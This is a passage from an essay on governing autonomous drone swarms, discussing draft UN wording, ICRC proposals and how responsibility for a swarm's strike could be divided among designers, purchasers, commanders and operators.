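When Verbruggen examined the talks in 2019, delegates had mentioned swarms only in passing. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology, working as a unit, that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. This wording leaves room for treating a whole swarm as a single system, which would make it natural to apply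 limits to the group. The experts had agreed it only provisionally.

The rest of the description could exclude most of the swarms in Ukraine, because their operators still find or select the targets. But in the attack on the lorry, the second warhead would still have fallen even if a person had approved all five targets. Verbruggen explains that autonomy in a swarm involves two relationships, one between the person and the group and another between each drone and the group. People can keep firm control of the group while leaving each drone almost free within it, so rules that cover only target selection miss this problem. She therefore argues that states should not judge swarms by the standards for munitions, and that some control after launch is necessary.

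The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes limits that would suit swarms better. It wants states to ban weapons that autonomously target people and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"). For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and an effective way to switch them off. The three opposing states replied that existing humanitarian law is enough.

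The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons concerns their effects, so it would not necessarily rule out leaderless swarms, even though these are the hardest kind to predict. A swarm's effects can be predictable even if nobody can say which drone will reach a radar first or by what route, provided people can be sure that the swarm will hit only that radar. To show this, a maker would have to test how the effects vary across many flights, because showing that each drone follows its rules would not be enough.

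### Who answers for what the swarm does

The Geneva draft states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this point in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts' meeting in March. The draft also refers to a chain of human command and control. This wording rules out blaming the swarm but leaves open which person in the chain should be held responsible.

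In practice, responsibility may fall on the operator. Verbruggen thinks people must remain fully accountable for what such systems do, but asks whether it is fair to place that burden on someone who struggles to control the weapon. She also warns that an operator who directs many machines at once may feel less responsible for the result, because people usually understand responsibility in terms of one person and one machine. An operator could therefore take too much of the blame for a mission after feeling too little responsibility during it.

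Longo proposes to avoid this by assigning responsibility to roles across the design, use and review of a system. Otherwise, everyone in the chain has an excuse. The designers can say that they built only an early version, the testers that it met its requirements, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operator that the system acted by itself. Longo writes mainly about disaster response but treats military use as part of the same problem.

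Longo adopts two conditions for meaningful human control from earlier philosophical work. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the facts and reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. The swarm at the lorry fails this condition because its rule did not reflect the commander's reason for wanting only one warhead. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and their own part in its effects. Whether the swarm meets this condition depends on who knew that smoke could make drones go out of turn.

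Applied to the lorry, a division by role might look like this:

| Role | What they would answer for |
|---|---|
| Designers | Treating a hidden drone as a lost one, and telling the buyer about it |
| The service that bought the swarm | Testing the group in smoke, training its operators and deciding where they may use it |
| Commander | Choosing this swarm for a target beside a house, and stating the limit of one warhead |
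| Operator | Passing on that limit, and acting on any warning that leaves time to act |

Under this division, an operator who had no warning and no way to recall the yellow drone would not be to blame for the second strike. The designers would be to blame if they had known about the fault and kept quiet. If they had warned the service, but the service had fielded the swarm without telling its commanders, most of the blame would shift to the service.

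Sharing responsibility among four parties risks leaving no one responsible, since each can blame the others. To prevent this, the service has to name a person for each duty before the flight. It also needs a record of what each person knew at the time, so that investigators do not judge them only by the outcome. This will be harder when the parties belong to different countries. Auterion, for example, has supplied tens of thousands of its drone kits to Ukraine, and a Ukrainian inquiry might have little power over an American programmer. Dividing responsibility in this way would not by itself change anyone's criminal liability.

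Longo also separates three explanations for a person's failure. The person may have been overloaded or unable to do the job, knowingly broken a rule, or reasonably disagreed with the rule. Each needs a different response. For instance, punishing an overloaded operator would leave the next one with the same impossible task.

Operators may still suffer after they are formally cleared of blame. Longo reviews research suggesting that people who operate remote systems can feel remorse even when they followed procedure and nobody holds them responsible. A constant flow of information can give them an exaggerated sense of control, but if the sensors are jammed, they are left powerless when they most need to act. If they come to doubt that the system's built-in criteria are fair, they may also stop trusting the organisation that told them to rely on it.
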